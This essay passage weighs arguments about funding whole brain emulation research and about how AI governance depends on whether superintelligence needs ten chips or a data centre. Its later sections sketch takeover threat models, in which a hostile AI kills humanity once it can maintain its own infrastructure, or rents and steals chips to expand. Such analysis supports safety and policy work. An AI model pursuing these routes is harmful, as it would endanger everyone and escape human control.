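Supporters of emulation research hope it will help with alignment, the problem of making AI want what people want. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* suggests that emulation could deepen our understanding of human nature enough to help. The two most detailed arguments against funding the research now are that it would achieve very little and that it would achieve too much.

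*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. The estimate is based on guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.2% of a year, or less than a day. Even raising neuroscience's contribution to 10%, to allow for a major discovery about how the brain computes, gives about two and a half days.

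The benefit is also tiny. The memo finds only one situation in which emulations might matter, a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI that gives time to build them. Suppose the moratorium has a chance h of collapsing each month and emulations take T months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the moratorium collapses during those Δ months, which has a probability of about hΔe^(−hT). This is highest when h = 1/T. If $100 million saves 0.3 months out of 12, the probability is at most 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3%, since the moratorium is unlikely to last exactly the most favourable time.

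The author also guesses there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, and a 10% chance that countries would then agree to a moratorium. If having emulations in time would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the expected reduction in risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1, or three in a million.

These figures can support a harsher verdict on the research. If an extra year to prepare for superintelligence would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points, then losing less than a day of preparation outweighs the research's benefit. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone is likely to expect a year to help more than that. But both numbers are products of guesses, so the comparison is too uncertain to settle whether the research is worth funding.

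*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* starts from different premises: superhuman AGI would most likely wipe out humanity, emulation is very hard, and nobody can reach it without first producing partial emulations. AI developers could train these into something powerful that lacked human values, for example by giving an emulated mouse a much larger cortex and training the result. The author thinks solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be wonderful, but solving 5% to 95% of them would be "quite bad", and expects a typical project to stop in that range.

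The two arguments are less contradictory than they seem. The memo's estimate is based on how little neuroscience has helped AI so far, which may be because researchers still understand so little of the brain. The other argument is about a project that gets most of the way to understanding it. The average effect of mostly unsuccessful research could be close to zero even if the rare successes were very dangerous.

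The most important missing knowledge is how synapses change over hours and days. According to the memo, nobody has tried to work out the full rules for a single type of neuron. Without them, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the author doubts that emulated people who stay accurate for only 30 seconds could save the world, however many worked together, but thinks a month might be enough. The rules that would make an emulation useful for that long are also what the builders of a brain-like AGI would most want to know.

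Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at complete emulation would probably do harm, but he defends mapping the brain's wiring. He argues that a map would show little about how the cortex learns, because it is a snapshot, and that tens of thousands of papers already describe the cortex. The map could show much more about the circuits behind human drives, which alignment researchers need to understand. The author replies that publishing a map would probably still make partial emulations easier to build, and that an emulation project would map the cortex as well.

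Another commenter thinks the danger is irrelevant, because companies will build superintelligence anyway unless governments ban advanced AI, and if governments do ban it, emulation is the safest thing to fund. The author answers that a ban is hardest to maintain against research that needs few computers, and emulation projects would keep producing discoveries that help that kind of research. Byrnes's distinction seems the most useful, because it lets us judge a project by which part of the brain it would explain. How well it works depends on whether he is right that studying the cortex would reveal little more that helps people build AI.

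### If a few chips are enough

A rule covering only training runs at least as large as GPT-4's would miss the system Byrnes expects, which would take a thousandth as much compute to train. The world may already have enough AI chips for 4.5 million groups to each train such a system on ten H100s. A rule strict enough to catch the dangerous project would also cover university laboratories and small companies worldwide.

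In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only slightly. He thinks the crucial work will come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, and he sees almost no chance that governments will regulate them. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he points out that the United States once tried to restrict the export of an algorithm and failed, first in practice and then in court. The post itself is more optimistic that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay emulation research considerably, though not forever.

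Campaigns against LLMs might help the researchers who worry Byrnes most, because those researchers can present their own methods, perhaps sincerely, as a safer alternative. AI that needs less energy and data would have benefits, but the same savings would also keep a dangerous system below a limit on computing power.

If takeoff lasted two years at most, as Byrnes expects, there would be little time to test weaker versions. The developers would not need revenue to pay for huge data centres, so they could keep improving a system instead of releasing it. It might become superintelligent during testing, before anyone outside had used it. Test results would also go out of date quickly, because a system that keeps learning might soon be able to do things it had failed at.

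Byrnes thinks weaker systems could not help much with alignment either, because by the time they were good enough at research to contribute, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence. He therefore wants researchers to work out how to give a superintelligence good motives and how to test it in isolation while the method still seems irrelevant.

Byrnes expects that neither secrecy nor publication would leave enough time to test and prepare. Secrecy might give the leading group some months for testing, but it would also keep outsiders from checking the system or preparing for it. Publication would let outsiders help, but it would also let thousands of other groups build their own systems.

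Low computing needs would also remove a reason for a hostile AI to keep people alive. An AI that killed everyone would lose the workers who run its power stations and chip factories. But Byrnes thinks that if the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of artificial minds, those minds could soon learn to maintain and rebuild what they needed.

### If it takes a data centre

Most of these problems would be easier to manage if superintelligence needed tens of thousands of chips. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors would have few places to look. A government could require developers to test each system before training a larger one, and countries could check whether others were obeying a moratorium.

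| Measure | If ten chips are enough | If it takes tens of thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking data centres | Misses most groups that could build the system | Finds nearly all of them |
| Limiting the size of training runs | Works only if the limit also covers small laboratories | Stops the project without affecting most research |
| Testing weaker versions | May have only weeks or months | Can take place before each larger training run |
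| Protecting chips from theft | Limits the number of copies, perhaps briefly | May stop a stolen system from running at all |
| Alignment research | Has to come before the system looks impressive | Can also use weaker versions |

Protecting chips has some value in both cases. A superintelligence that started on ten chips would want many more, and preventing it from renting or stealing them would limit how much thinking it could do. But Byrnes doubts that any defence would hold for long against a mind much better than the defenders at finding weaknesses.

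Ryan Greenblatt's forecast falls between the two columns, because he expects training the first brain-like systems to take about as much compute as training GPT-4 did. A compute limit set at that level could cover the first version, and governments would have some time to act before researchers got later versions below the limit.

Even the measures in the right-hand column would not work indefinitely. If the computation needed to match an existing AI ability keeps falling by a factor of about 20 a year, an ability that requires 100,000 chips today would require 5,000 after one year, 250 after two and about a dozen after three.
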